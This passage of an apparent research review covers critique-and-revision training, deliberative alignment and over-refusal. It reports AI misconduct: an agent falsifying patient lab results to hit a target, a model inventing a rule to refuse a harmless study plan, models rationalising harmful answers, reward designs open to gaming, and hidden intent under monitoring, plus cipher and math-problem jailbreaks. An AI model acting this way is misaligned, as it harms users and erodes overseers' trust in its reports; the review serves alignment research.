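The gap between how a model acts and how it later judges its actions can be large when the model is under pressure. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models tasks in which breaking a rule was the easiest way to hit a target. In one, the system prompt told an agent to recruit only patients who met a clinical trial's medical criteria. The agent had to invite at least 50 but found only 30 who were eligible. One model overwrote the lab results of 25 ineligible patients, reasoning that the values might be data entry errors. The researchers later had each model judge its own runs. The eleven models that had misbehaved each recognized between 61% and 96% of their violations as unethical, and together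 they recognized 83% of the 298 violations.

This supports Bell and colleagues' explanation, since the models broke the rules while the rules were in the prompt. The 83% would mean little if the models judged every run misaligned. Four of them also served as judges for the whole benchmark, and any two of those four agreed on whether a run was misaligned at least 86% of the time, so at least those four were distinguishing good runs from bad ones.

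The false alarm rate is easier to measure when a program can check the answers. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a model wrote formal specifications, which state precisely what a program must do, and then judged them. Tests showed that 336 of its 527 specifications were right and 191 were wrong. The model flagged 142 of the wrong ones and 26 of the right ones. Discarding everything it flagged would raise the share of correct specifications from 64% to 86%. A developer could filter prompted drafts the same way instead of revising them, if prompts were plentiful.

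Judging against a behavioral principle is harder, because the judge can take the wording too literally. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested models against their developers' published rules, using a model from the same developer as the judge. The judges rated Anthropic's model as following its rules 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. The researchers chose test questions to draw out both good and bad answers, so these figures overstate how often the models break the rules in ordinary use. Some of the reported violations were also the judge's mistakes. One OpenAI rule on imminent harm calls for disclaimers and generic advice, and judges marked down answers that explained how to perform CPR. A reviser acting on that verdict would have removed potentially life-saving instructions.

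The gap also varies a good deal between models and tasks. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) compared what models wrote with how they judged it in 3,951 tests and found that agreement between the two depended on both the model and the type of test, even after correcting for chance.

Fine-tuning can reverse the gap, making a model better at following constraints but worse at stating them. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), a model fine-tuned to avoid certain ingredients when describing dishes went from 4% to 90% compliance, but its ability to state the constraints, already poor, fell from 0.48 to 0.16 on a five-point scale. This matters to a developer who trains a model on revised answers and then uses it to revise the next batch. Bell and colleagues similarly got worse results when they ran Reflect with their fine-tuned models than with the ordinary model. They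 suggest that the fine-tuned models had learned to mention principles by name, which let weak drafts pass the self-evaluation. A developer would therefore do better to keep the original model as the reviser.

The explanation fits Reflect fairly well, since drafts there often left out something that the constitution required. It probably explains less of the difficult-advice result. Claude Sonnet 4 was advising a user with part of the constitution in view, so probably few of its drafts recommended sabotage or fraud. Kutasov and colleagues believe that a model learns more from the reasons in an answer than from the choice itself, so step 6 may have worked mainly by improving the reasoning in drafts that were already acceptable. If so, revising only answers that fail a principle, as Reflect does, would have left most of those drafts unchanged and lost much of the benefit.

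### What the rewrite costs and when to skip it

In Lowet and Kurzeja's version of the pipeline, Claude invents a scenario, then drafts the prompt, writes a trial answer, rewrites the prompt, writes the real answer, rewrites that answer and scores the result. Of the six calls that follow the invention of the scenario, rewriting the prompt takes two, because the trial answer exists only to guide it, and rewriting the answer takes one. In the ablations by Kutasov and colleagues, rewriting the prompt lowered the misalignment rate by about one point, which could be chance, while rewriting the answer lowered it by eighteen. A developer who needs to save money should drop the prompt rewriting first, although realistic prompts may have benefits that the honeypot tests do not measure.

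The answer rewrite also uses few tokens, because Claude rereads only one of the constitution's 39 sections, which average under 900 tokens by Lowet and Kurzeja's count. Filtering wastes more than rewriting does. Lowet and Kurzeja began with 4,000 advice scenarios and kept 1,960 transcripts, partly because they required a score of at least 9 out of 10 for alignment and 8 for realism. They had also found that a third of the system prompts opened with the same label, and they capped that label at under 1% of the data.

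When a developer uses revision to generate training data, the computation for each rewrite is done once. A chatbot that revises its answers while the user waits needs extra computation for every question, so there is more reason to revise only the drafts that fail a check.

A prompted draft is probably enough when a capable model works from familiar principles. For example, GPT-4.1 mini's drafts almost never broke the constitution of honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, so a developer could discard the failures. Rewriting is more useful when the principles are unusual or numerous, or when a small model writes the drafts. It also helps more when the training data has to demonstrate good reasoning, because filtering doesn't help if none of the drafts is well reasoned.

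Whether current models still need the separate rewrite is an open question. It would be fairly easy to test, because every run of the pipeline already produces the unrewritten answers. A developer could train one model on those answers and another on their rewritten versions, with the same filtering and the same number of tokens, and compare the two models' misalignment rates.

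## Keeping the critique or the reasoning in the training data

SL-CAI answers questions immediately because Bai and colleagues deleted the critiques before training. A developer can instead keep the critique, or other written reasoning, before the final answer in the training text. The model then learns to write similar reasoning before each answer.

### What the model learns from the longer text

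With the critique discarded, SFT raises $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of the revised answer $y$ given the prompt $x$. With the reasoning $k$ kept, it raises

$$p(k, y \mid x) = p(k \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, k).$$

The first factor teaches the model how to reason about a request, and the second teaches it to give an answer that fits the reasoning. At inference, the model can use hundreds of tokens in $k$ to work out what a principle requires before it starts its answer.

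Generating the critique or reasoning takes extra money and time, but it gives the developer a text to inspect for every answer, and the model may learn to apply principles it never saw in training. SL-CAI was unlikely to learn this because its training pairs contained no principles.

If the training data also includes harmful drafts, SFT teaches the model to write them. Developers therefore place the draft and the reasoning between special markers and show users only what comes after. The model still writes the harmful draft, but it also learns to check it.

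### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI developed a version of this for its o-series models, which reason at length before they answer. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), written by Melody Guan and colleagues, introduced a procedure with four steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. Put the safety rules for the prompt's category (such as illicit behavior) in the system prompt, and have the model reason and answer with the rules in view.
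3. Filter the results with a judge model that can read the rules, then delete the rules and fine-tune on the prompt, reasoning and answer.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, where the same judge provides the reward.

Steps 2 and 3 are context distillation that keeps the reasoning in the training data. Because the reasoning cites and applies the rules, the model learns their content even though they are no longer in its prompt. A model trained only on answers has to infer the rules from examples. According to OpenAI, this wastes data and leads to badly placed boundaries between what a model accepts and refuses.

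In one of OpenAI's examples, a user writes in a letter-substitution cipher to ask how he can take payments for a porn site without the police tracing him, and tells the model not to print the decoded message. In its reasoning, the model decodes the request, notices the trick, recalls the rule against helping people break the law and decides to refuse. The user sees only an apology and a refusal without the reasons, which is evasive by the standard of the 2022 method. Training on the reasoning does not make the answer more open, because the developer still chooses what the final answers in the data look like.

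In the safety report for o1, the first of these models, OpenAI (2024) compared it with GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, standard set: safe answers | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful requests, harder set: safe answers | 71.3% | 92% |
| Toxic real conversations: safe answers | 94.5% | 98% |
| Harmless requests that look harmful: answered | 92.4% | 94% |
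| Harmful requests with images: safe answers | 99% | 96% |
| Harmless requests with images: answered | 48% | 96% |

o1 refused more of the harmful text requests without refusing more of the harmless ones. With images, it gave up three points of safety and stopped refusing half of the harmless requests. However, the two models differ in much more than their safety training, so the table cannot show how much of the gain came from deliberative alignment or how much from keeping the reasoning in the data.

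### What open models learned from the same recipe

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tried the method on open models. Their six student models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, learned from the reasoning of seven other models, a large change from OpenAI's model, which learned from its own.

Larger teachers gave safer answers but did not reliably produce safer students. Small teachers clearly harmed their students. For example, a 14-billion-parameter student's scores on math and general knowledge fell by 48% to 57% when it learned from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. Reasoning makes up most of the training text, so a student that copies a weak model's reasoning probably picks up its weaknesses on every kind of task.

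The students learned to reason in the teachers' style but still gave some harmful answers. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt, and for many of the prompts where a student had failed on a single try, more than half of the eight were safe. When a student gave an unsafe answer, its internal activations were also closer to those of the same model before training. Choosing the answer with the least similar activations cut the rate of successful attacks by 28% to 35%, depending on the test, but lowered math scores by 8% and general knowledge scores by 11%. The problem remained after reinforcement learning, when the same selection rule still cut successful attacks by 22% to 48%. These results suggest that the new reasoning did not fully replace the old behavior.

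### From refusing to safe completion

OpenAI built GPT-5's safety training on deliberative alignment. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains that the earlier training had taught models to comply or refuse based mostly on the request's apparent intent. OpenAI's o3 model supplied the electrical values needed to ignite a pyrotechnic compound from a distance when asked in neutral engineering language, but refused when a blunter prompt asked for the same information.

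The new SFT data came from the same steps of adding the rules, recording the reasoning and answer, filtering, and deleting the rules. But the added instruction now offered three choices: answer fully, give only general and safe guidance, or decline with a brief reason and an alternative. In reinforcement learning, the reward was the product of two scores between 0 and 1,

$$r = h \cdot s,$$

where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety. A useful answer that breaks a rule seriously earns nothing, and a bare refusal earns little because it is unhelpful.

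In a controlled comparison with the older refusal training, the new version was safer on requests with unclear intent and about equally safe on the rest. On malicious requests, its safe answers scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, largely because they included explanations and alternatives. Both versions were reasoning models, so the comparison shows the value of better target answers, not of keeping the reasoning.

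### Drafting first and checking afterwards

In deliberative alignment, the model reasons about the request before it writes an answer. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoned Safety Alignment* that this is the wrong order for jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request. The disguise may hide the question's intent, but an attempted answer will usually reveal it. Their method, Answer-Then-Check, trains a model to write a short summary of the answer it would give, check the summary against safety policies, and then either answer or refuse.

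Cao and colleagues built 80,426 examples, 56% of them from harmless requests. For harmful requests, an uncensored model wrote the intended answer, a second model summarized it, and a third explained which policy it broke. The trained models resisted jailbreaks better than 13 other defenses, while rarely refusing harmless requests. Training on only 500 examples worked about as well as training on the full set. To save time on ordinary questions, they added 1,000 examples of direct answers, which taught the model to skip the safety check when it wasn't needed.

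*QA-LIGN* (Dineen, RRV et al., 2025) also used 500 examples, each containing a draft, a reflection on its faults and a revision. The starting model was a version of Llama 3.1 tuned to comply with harmful requests. After SFT it was still largely unsafe, but it had learned to draft, reflect and revise. The safety gains came from reinforcement learning, which lowered the success rate of attacks by up to 68.7%. To produce the reward, a judge model answered 167 fixed questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness for both the draft and the revision.

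If $R_1$ is the draft's score and $R_2$ the revision's, both between −1 and 1, an improved revision earned

$$R_1 + R_2 + 10\,(R_2 - R_1) = 11R_2 - 9R_1.$$

Dineen and colleagues added the bonus to encourage genuine self-correction, but the minus sign means a worse draft raises the reward. A perfect draft left unchanged earns 2, while the worst possible draft followed by a perfect revision earns 20. A model trained long enough on this reward could learn to write bad drafts on purpose, and its trace would then show it correcting a mistake it would not otherwise have made.

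### How Reflect-Reasoning works

Reflect-Reasoning, which Bell and colleagues published in November 2026, keeps every step of the loop in the training text. It also leaves the constitution in the prompt, during both training and use, because it is meant to teach a model to follow whatever principles the prompt contains.

Each training text contains a draft, plus the brief reasoning and KEEP-or-REVISE verdict described earlier. If the verdict is REVISE, the text also contains a critique and a revised answer. In one example, the draft flatly refuses to assist with separatist activities. The reasoning is that the caution is appropriate but the draft offers no lawful alternative. After the critique, the revised answer still refuses but suggests peaceful routes such as community forums and educational campaigns.

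Each prompt contains 8 to 15 principles from the pool of 125 mentioned earlier, which people supplied in previous studies. The questions combine two sets of red-team prompts, conversations on controversial topics and 4,326 factual questions. Bell and colleagues discarded some of the KEEP examples so that two thirds of the SFT data showed a revision.

The second stage is reinforcement learning with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several outputs for the same prompt and strengthens those that score better than the group's average. The reward is a weighted sum of six parts:

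- **Format:** up to 1 for using the markers correctly and acting on the verdict.
- **Draft:** 1, 0 or −1, depending on whether a judge model prefers the draft to an answer from the original model, rates them equal or prefers the original.
- **Revision:** the same comparison between the revision and the draft, with a cap on the penalty for a worse revision and 0 for KEEP.
- **Both:** 2 if the draft and the revision each win.
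- **Rank:** from 1 for the best final answer in the group to −1 for the worst.
- **Length:** 0 up to 512 tokens, falling gradually to −1.

Comparing the draft with the original model's answer guards against the flaw in QA-LIGN's reward, because a deliberately bad draft would lose. But the reward still favors revising. If the six weights are equal, the draft has beaten the original model's answer, and ties, rank and length have no effect, KEEP gets 1 from the judge's comparisons, while a revision gets 4 if it wins and at least 0 if it loses. Revising therefore has the higher expected reward whenever its chance of winning is above one in four.

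The trained models revised over 90% of their drafts on test prompts chosen to be difficult. Qwen3.8-27B revised all of them, compared with 21% for the untrained model when it was only prompted to run the loop. The trained models had almost stopped deciding whether to revise, and a developer who wants to save tokens on easy questions would need to change the reward.

### What each stage of training added

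Bell and colleagues tested the models on 16 principles that were not in the training pool. Claude Opus 4.8 judged which of two answers followed the principles better, with ties counting as half a win. For Tulu-3-8B, a small open model, Bell and colleagues also tested two partial versions of the method.

| Training of Tulu-3-8B | Wins against the untrained model with the principles in its system prompt | Wins against the untrained model prompted to run the loop |
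|---|---|---|
| SFT on the traces only | 78.2% | 64.4% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning with untrained Tulu as judge | 89.2% | 79.7% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning with a stronger judge | 94.7% | 86.9% |

SFT alone produced a clear gain, and reinforcement learning added 16.5 and 22.5 points. Using untrained Tulu as the judge accounted for about two thirds of that added gain. This suggests that the model could already recognize better answers and needed training to write them, though the SFT traces came mostly from the much stronger GPT-4.1.

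The skill carried over to new fields, but unevenly. With principles drawn from medical ethics, trained models beat the system prompt in 63.0% to 90.5% of comparisons. In finance they won 51.5% to 82.4%, and the lowest figure, for Mistral-7B, is indistinguishable from no gain. Legal principles gave the worst results, which Bell and colleagues put in an appendix because they did not trust the judge on legal questions. The trained Qwen won only 15.8% of comparisons against the system prompt with 12 legal principles, and 48.7% with all 53. Human raters preferred the trained model on legal questions, but they saw answers from a different model, so their votes don't show that the judge was wrong about Qwen.

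Bell and colleagues also reproduced Constitutional AI on Olmo-3-7B, an open model, and compared it with Reflect-Reasoning on the same model. On the 16 new principles, Reflect-Reasoning won 76.8% of comparisons when the Constitutional AI model had no constitution in its prompt. This setup favors Reflect-Reasoning, because the judge scored the Constitutional AI model on principles that were not in its prompt. Adding the principles to the prompt did not help, and the Constitutional AI model lost 77.1% of comparisons. In finance, however, adding them reduced Reflect-Reasoning's share of wins from 78.8% to 59.0%. These tests measure how well a model adopts a new constitution, which Constitutional AI was not designed to teach.

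Refusals improved as the 2022 researchers had wanted. Trained and untrained models refused about equally often, but only 7.5% of the trained models' refusals were blunt, compared with 18.1% with a system prompt. The share of refusals that offered an alternative grounded in the principles rose from 66.4% to 91.1%.

A model that follows any principles it is given might also follow harmful ones. When Bell and colleagues supplied a harmful constitution, both the trained and untrained models complied with harmful requests less than 0.5% of the time. Without a constitution, each gave harmful answers to direct harmful requests 7.5% of the time.

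### The cost of longer outputs

Averaged over models and tests, a trained model wrote 1,424 tokens per question, about six times as many as the untrained model with a system prompt. Running the loop through separate prompts took only 805 output tokens but far more input tokens, because the input at each step included the constitution and the draft. By these figures, the trained model is cheaper than the prompted loop only if an output token costs less than about 3.2 times as much as an input token.

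The final answers, without the reasoning, were also about twice as long as the prompted loop's (163% longer for Qwen and 64% for Tulu). Bell and colleagues had instructed their judge not to prefer long answers, but it may have done so anyway, so they looked at cases where both methods had revised and the trained model's answer was no longer than the loop's. Tulu still won 75.8% of these and Mistral 73.1%. Olmo-3-7B won 45.2%, with a margin of error of 12 points, so its advantage may have come from length. Qwen had too few short answers to test.

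### How far people agreed with the judge

Bell and colleagues hired 162 people to make the same comparisons. The majority of raters preferred the trained model's answer in about 85% of comparisons, and Claude preferred it in about 91%. Claude matched the human majority on 90% to 100% of items in the three main test areas when the trained model was compared with the plain system prompt, but on only 47% to 61% when it was compared with the prompted loop. Raters could also call two answers similar, so chance agreement would be below half.

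Individual votes show the same gap. People preferred the trained model to the prompted loop in 57% of votes on finance, 69% on medicine and 70% on the new general principles. Claude's figures for the same comparisons were 85%, 90% and 84%. People disagreed about these pairs, and each set contained fewer than 30 questions with a clear majority, but the 86.9% in the table above probably overstates how often a person would see an improvement over prompting the loop.

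### Whether the reasoning shows why the model answered

People can read a reasoning trace and find faults that the answer alone would hide. OpenAI used a GPT-4o monitor to search 102,443 o1-preview responses to synthetic prompts for signs of deception. In 91, the model had invented a policy and then withheld information to comply with it. In a similar case, a user wanted help with a study plan for a university application. The model reasoned that this was a kind of academic cheating it wasn't allowed to help with, but told the user only that it couldn't help. The reasoning misstated the rules but apparently gave the real reason for the refusal, so a developer could see what to fix. The case also shows a risk of deleting the rules after training, since a model that has to recall its rules can misremember them.

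Other evidence is less encouraging. Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b on reasoning and answers that followed a constitution, then used reinforcement learning to reward harmful answers to requests rewritten as math problems. By the end, the model argued in its reasoning before 92% of its harmful answers that its rules did not apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". After the same reinforcement learning, the original model did this for only 34% of its harmful answers and often treated the request as an ordinary math problem. The reward, rather than the argument, most likely caused the harmful answers. The constitution-trained model had learned to discuss its rules before answering, and it kept doing so but reached the conclusion that was now rewarded.

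The way developers produce the traces can encourage this. When Cao and colleagues generated safety checks for harmless requests, they told the model to explain why the content broke no policy. For harmful requests, they gave it the policy that another model had already identified. The model therefore wrote each analysis after being given the verdict, while the student learned to write the analysis first. A student can imitate such analyses perfectly without learning to use analysis to reach a verdict.

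In reinforcement learning, Yuan and colleagues' reward models score responses using only the prompt and the final answer. Khursheed and colleagues also left the reasoning unscored, citing Baker and colleagues' finding that penalizing suspicious reasoning taught models to hide their intent. Leaving the reasoning unscored avoids that pressure, but it also means that training doesn't directly reward accurate reasoning.

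Bell and colleagues scored the drafts, the final answers, the format and the total length, but not the accuracy of the critiques. Qwen's critiques shrank from an average of 488 tokens when prompted to 137 after training, while its revisions grew from 655 tokens to 1,297. The shorter critiques may have been more efficient, or the revisions may have come to depend on them less.

The earlier test, in which the reviser gets a critique of a different draft, could settle this, and the markers in each trace make it easy to run. Developers could change the verdict in the same way and let the model continue from there.

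## How the fine-tuned model behaves before reinforcement learning

Anthropic's finished 2022 assistant went through reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning, so its behavior reflects both stages. Bai and colleagues also had people chat with SL-CAI, the model before reinforcement learning, and those conversations are the most direct evidence of what training on revisions does alone.

### The 2022 crowdworker comparisons

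In each test conversation, a crowdworker wrote the human side and two models each replied at every turn. The worker then chose the more helpful reply or, in red-team conversations, the more harmless one. Bai and colleagues collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, covering 24 model snapshots saved at different points in training.

They converted the choices into Elo scores, a rating system borrowed from chess. A model that leads another by $\Delta$ points should win a share of comparisons equal to

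$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}.$$

A lead of 100 Elo points means that people choose the stronger model about 64% of the time, and a lead of 200 points means about 76%. Bai and colleagues' April 2022 paper treated one point of preference model score as about 174 Elo points. Only differences between Elo scores matter, so the researchers could set the zero anywhere, and they set it at SL-CAI in their plots of the reinforcement learning runs.

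| Model | Helpfulness compared with SL-CAI | Harmlessness compared with SL-CAI |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no further training | Lower | Lower |
| Helpful-only (RLHF on human helpfulness labels) | Higher | Lower |
| Human-label (RLHF on human helpfulness and harmlessness labels) | Higher | Higher |

The researchers plotted the other scores but didn't give the numbers, so the order of the models is clearer than the distances between them. If they spread the comparisons evenly, each snapshot took part in about 860 for helpfulness and 680 for harmlessness. The standard error of a win rate would then be about two percentage points, or about 13 Elo points, so the tests could detect fairly small differences.

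The helpful-only model is a more demanding comparison than the pretrained model, which is easy to beat. SL-CAI learned to be helpful by imitating the helpful-only model's answers to ordinary requests, and a model trained this way is usually slightly less helpful than the one it imitates. In addition, nearly three quarters of SL-CAI's training examples were revisions, many of which declined a request. Bai and colleagues did not vary the proportion of revisions, so it is unclear which of these two factors reduced helpfulness more.

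SL-CAI scored lower on harmlessness than the human-label model, even though the researchers suspect that the instruction to prefer reasoned answers to evasive ones lowered the human-label model's score. If they are right, the scores understate how far SL-CAI fell behind. Some of SL-CAI's answers were probably still harmful, because supervised fine-tuning makes good answers more likely without penalizing bad ones.

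Bai and colleagues also trained a language model to predict, on a scale from 0 to 4, how successful a red-teamer would consider an attack. They used it to score 256 answers to each of 64 new red-team prompts. The reinforcement learning runs that started from SL-CAI became steadily less harmful by this score, so by this measure too, SL-CAI had left some harm to remove. The researchers caution that the score may be poorly calibrated because crowdworkers use the scale differently.

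### Answers that give reasons

Bai and colleagues did not report how often SL-CAI was evasive. The revisions it was trained on rarely were, and RL-CAI, the model produced by reinforcement learning, almost never was. Since SFT trains a model to copy the style of its training answers, SL-CAI probably gave reasons too.

The printed examples of this contrast also compare RL-CAI with the human-label model. When asked why prisons are full of Black and Brown people, the human-label model refused to respond to "this content", while RL-CAI described racial disparities in arrests, charges and sentences. When asked about the best career path for a woman, the human-label model declined again and RL-CAI gave advice. But when a user said her husband hit her, the human-label model gave clear advice and named a hotline. In these examples, it mostly evaded questions about race, religion and gender, which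 suggests that it had learned to associate certain words with refusing.

With too much reinforcement learning, RL-CAI also scolded users or added stock reassurances to most red-team answers, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues describe this as over-optimization against the preference model, so these faults should not count against SFT on revisions. A supervised model can still pick up stock phrases if its training answers contain them.

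### Fine-tuning on 1,664 Reflect revisions

Bell and colleagues tested how much a far smaller set of revisions could change a current model. They ran Reflect with the constitution of twelve unusual principles on questions from a large collection of real chatbot conversations, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on 1,664 of the revised answers. They tested the fine-tuned model with no principles in its prompt, and GPT-4.1 scored its answers on each principle from 1 to 5.

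The average rose from 1.68 to 4.60, close to the 4.65 that the original model reached with the full Reflect procedure, but without the extra tokens. Only about half of the training examples omitted the constitution, so the model learned to work without it from roughly 830 examples.

The starting score is low mostly because of the principles chosen. An ordinary assistant would not normally include a postcolonial critique or a poetic framing unless it had seen the list. The experiment therefore shows that SFT can teach a model a fixed and very distinctive set of requirements, but it gives little evidence about whether the same amount of data would remove harmful behavior.

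Bell and colleagues also trained a version with DPO on 1,364 pairs, each made up of a Reflect draft and its revision. It scored 1.70, barely above the untrained model. The DPO run took about 680 updates with a learning-rate multiplier of 0.1, while SFT took about 1,660 updates with a multiplier of 2, so the low score doesn't show that preference training fails on such data. The pairs may also have contained little to learn from. The model wrote its drafts with the constitution in its prompt, so many drafts already followed it, and the revisions often changed only a few sentences.

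### Copying the form of an aligned answer

The fine-tuned models did well on their own but made the Reflect loop worse. This was probably because naming a principle was enough for a weak draft to pass the self-evaluation. Bell and colleagues also suggest that a nearly aligned answer is harder to critique than a plainly bad one, so the drafts that failed the check may also have improved less.

In their trolling example, an untuned model's draft answer about online harassment mentions the Japanese idea of "ma", African Ubuntu philosophy, Buddhist compassion and restorative practices in Indigenous communities. A model could learn this pattern as a template, touching on each principle in a sentence, and apply it to any question. The GPT-4.1 judge is probably biased toward explicit mentions, so the same habit that made the self-evaluation misleading could also have inflated the 4.60 score.

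No human ratings of the fine-tuned models were reported, so it is unclear how much the models learned to cite their principles rather than apply them. One test would be to delete the phrases that name a principle from a tuned model's answers and score them again. If the scores fell sharply, the model had mostly learned to cite its principles. Another test would be to ask questions where applying a principle changes the decision, so that mentioning it is not enough. Bell and colleagues proposed training future models to critique and revise better, which Reflect-Reasoning later did.

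### Refusing harmless requests

A model can also copy the form of a refusal. It then declines harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, a failure known as over-refusal or false refusal. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, traced part of the problem to the opening sentence of the training answers. They fine-tuned pretrained models on 1,024 general instructions and 256 harmful requests with safe answers, and varied only the wording of the safe answers. Some had a stock refusal such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", some had only the reasons, and some had both. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

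| Safe answers in the training data | Harmful requests answered (AdvBench) | Harmful requests answered (MaliciousInstruct) | Harmless look-alikes answered (XSTest) | Harmless look-alikes answered (OKTest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Stock refusal only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| Reasons only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Reasons that name the request | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |

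Removing the stock refusal from the training data let the model answer many more harmless questions. For example, the model trained on reasons alone explained how to blow up a balloon, which the model trained on refusals with reasons declined to do. The model trained on reasons alone also answered a few more harmful requests. Mistral-7B followed the same pattern. On four tests that include jailbreaks, both models were about as safe when trained on reasons alone as when trained on refusals and reasons together.

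The wording of the refusal was only part of the cause. When Kim and Kim began every reasons-only answer with "Thank you for asking!", the share of XSTest questions answered fell from 71% to 44%. Using 15 different refusal sentences instead of one raised the share from 39% to 55%. Any repeated opening seems to make it easier for the model to learn to give a fixed reply whenever it sees a suspicious word. In another experiment, they added the stock refusal only to training answers for requests containing the word "shoot", about a fifth of the safety examples. The model then answered 72% of harmless questions containing that word, down from 88%, while its answers to questions containing the other four test words barely changed compared with similar variants.

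This is relevant to the 2022 method because its revisions nearly match the best row of the table. The wifi revision mentions the specific request, gives reasons and has no stock apology, though it and the grocery-store revisions both use the phrase "strongly advise against".

The ordinary requests in the training mix also matter. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a dataset with about 5% refusals is often enough to make a model respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. The 2022 dataset had about fifteen times that share of revisions, although some of them engaged with the question. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports that models still showed strong over-refusal after Alpaca, a generic instruction dataset, was mixed in. Harmless requests built from the features that had triggered refusals worked much better. Bai and colleagues used ordinary help requests, which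 are closer to Alpaca, and their open-ended helpfulness conversations would rarely have exposed over-refusal.

### Training answers written by the model or by someone else

SFT can also damage abilities that have nothing to do with safety. Zhang's small Llama model, which lost helpfulness and kept repeating itself, is an extreme case. Part of the damage depends on how far the training answers lie from what the model would have written. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, put this precisely. Let $p$ be the model's distribution of answers to a prompt before training, $\alpha$ the share of them that a safety filter accepts, and $p^+$ the distribution of the accepted ones. For any set of accepted training answers with distribution $r$,

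$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,p) = -\ln \alpha + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,p^+).$$

The first term is the minimum change needed to make the model safe on that prompt. It is about 3.0 nats if the model gives the wifi question an acceptable answer 5% of the time, and 0.01 nats for a harmless question where 99% of its answers pass. The second term is the extra change from training on answers from another source, and it is zero only when the model trains on its own accepted answers.

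At a 5% acceptance rate, the developer would need about 20 samples for each usable answer. Lee and colleagues therefore told the model in its prompt that the request was harmful and that it should refuse, then trained it on the resulting answers without that instruction. This shifts the answers somewhat away from $p^+$ but makes many more of them acceptable. A critique-and-revision loop has a similar effect, since the model's own revisions replace drafts that would have failed. The result applies only loosely to SL-CAI, because SL-CAI is a pretrained model fine-tuned on revisions written by the helpful-only model.

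Lee and colleagues compared their data with several earlier datasets. The results below are for Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model. The first column averages three tests of harmful requests, and the last averages four tests of math and science.

| Safety training data | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 1.2% | 64.9 |
| Direct refusals without reasoning | 26.7% | 61.6% | 64.0 |
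| SafeChain, written by a larger model | 49.6% | 1.6% | 60.9 |
| STAR-1, the best 1,000 examples from a larger model | 30.6% | 10.8% | 65.0 |
| ThinkSafe, written by the model itself | 22.5% | 2.0% | 64.4 |

SafeChain is the closest comparison, because ThinkSafe used the same prompts and the same number of passes over the data. ThinkSafe's self-written answers made the model much safer and reduced its reasoning ability less. STAR-1 fits the theory less well, since its externally written answers did not harm reasoning at this size. On the 0.6-billion-parameter model, STAR-1 lowered the reasoning score by more than three points, while ThinkSafe lowered it by one. Lee and colleagues themselves note that a small divergence does not determine how well the trained model performs.

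Outside safety, a model trained on self-written data can keep its general ability but get worse at the new task. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) trained four models to call software tools. Ordinary SFT on the dataset's answers improved tool use but lowered the average on five general tests by 2 to 5 points. Qwen2.5-3B's instruction-following score fell from 53.3 to 40.3. In self-distillation, the model being trained writes its own answers and learns from a copy of itself that has seen the correct answer. This preserved more general ability on three of the four models. But Llama-3.1-8B, which kept all of its general ability, became worse at the new task, falling from 52.6% to 35.1%.

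A model can write good training answers for itself only if it can already produce them with some help. Most instruction-following models can refuse to help a burglar when told to, so harmlessness is a good candidate for training data that the model writes itself. If the model lacks the ability, a developer can have a stronger model write the answers and the model being trained reword them, as Wen and colleagues did for their safety examples.

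### What reinforcement learning inherits

The supervised stage gives reinforcement learning good answers to reward, but the AI-written comparisons also need bad ones, because the preference model learns most from a pair with one good answer and one bad. If a share $p$ of the model's answers to red-team prompts is good, two independent samples form such a pair with probability $2p(1-p)$. Of the 182,831 harmlessness pairs, about 370 would contain this contrast if 0.1% of answers were good, about 77,000 if 30% were, and about 3,600 if 99% were.

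The calculation exaggerates the effect by treating every answer as either good or bad, but it explains why Bai and colleagues wanted varied answers as well as better ones. If a supervised model always gives the same adequate refusal, there is little to compare. *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025) describes a later method that relies on variation among answers. After SFT on a model's own guided answers, the method samples several answers to each prompt without the guideline and pairs a correct one with an incorrect one. Prompts where every answer is correct produce no pair, so the preference stage concentrates on the errors that remain after SFT.

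It is uncertain how much the starting point mattered in 2022, because every RL-CAI run began from SL-CAI and there is no run without the supervised stage to compare. Bai and colleagues had stopped starting their ordinary RLHF models from context-distilled ones, because reinforcement learning improved the models so much more than distillation did that the head start brought little benefit. That finding may not apply to RL-CAI, since the RLHF models learned from human comparisons, and a rare behavior such as a reasoned refusal may depend more on the starting point than ordinary helpfulness does.

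### When better supervised data replaces reinforcement learning

RL-CAI was significantly more harmless than SL-CAI, but this does not necessarily show that SFT on model-written answers is only a preparation for reinforcement learning. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that the usual evidence for that view is misleading. In many open-source projects at the time, GPT-3.5 wrote the supervised answers and the stronger GPT-4 judged the comparisons, so reinforcement learning might only have been making up for weak supervised data.

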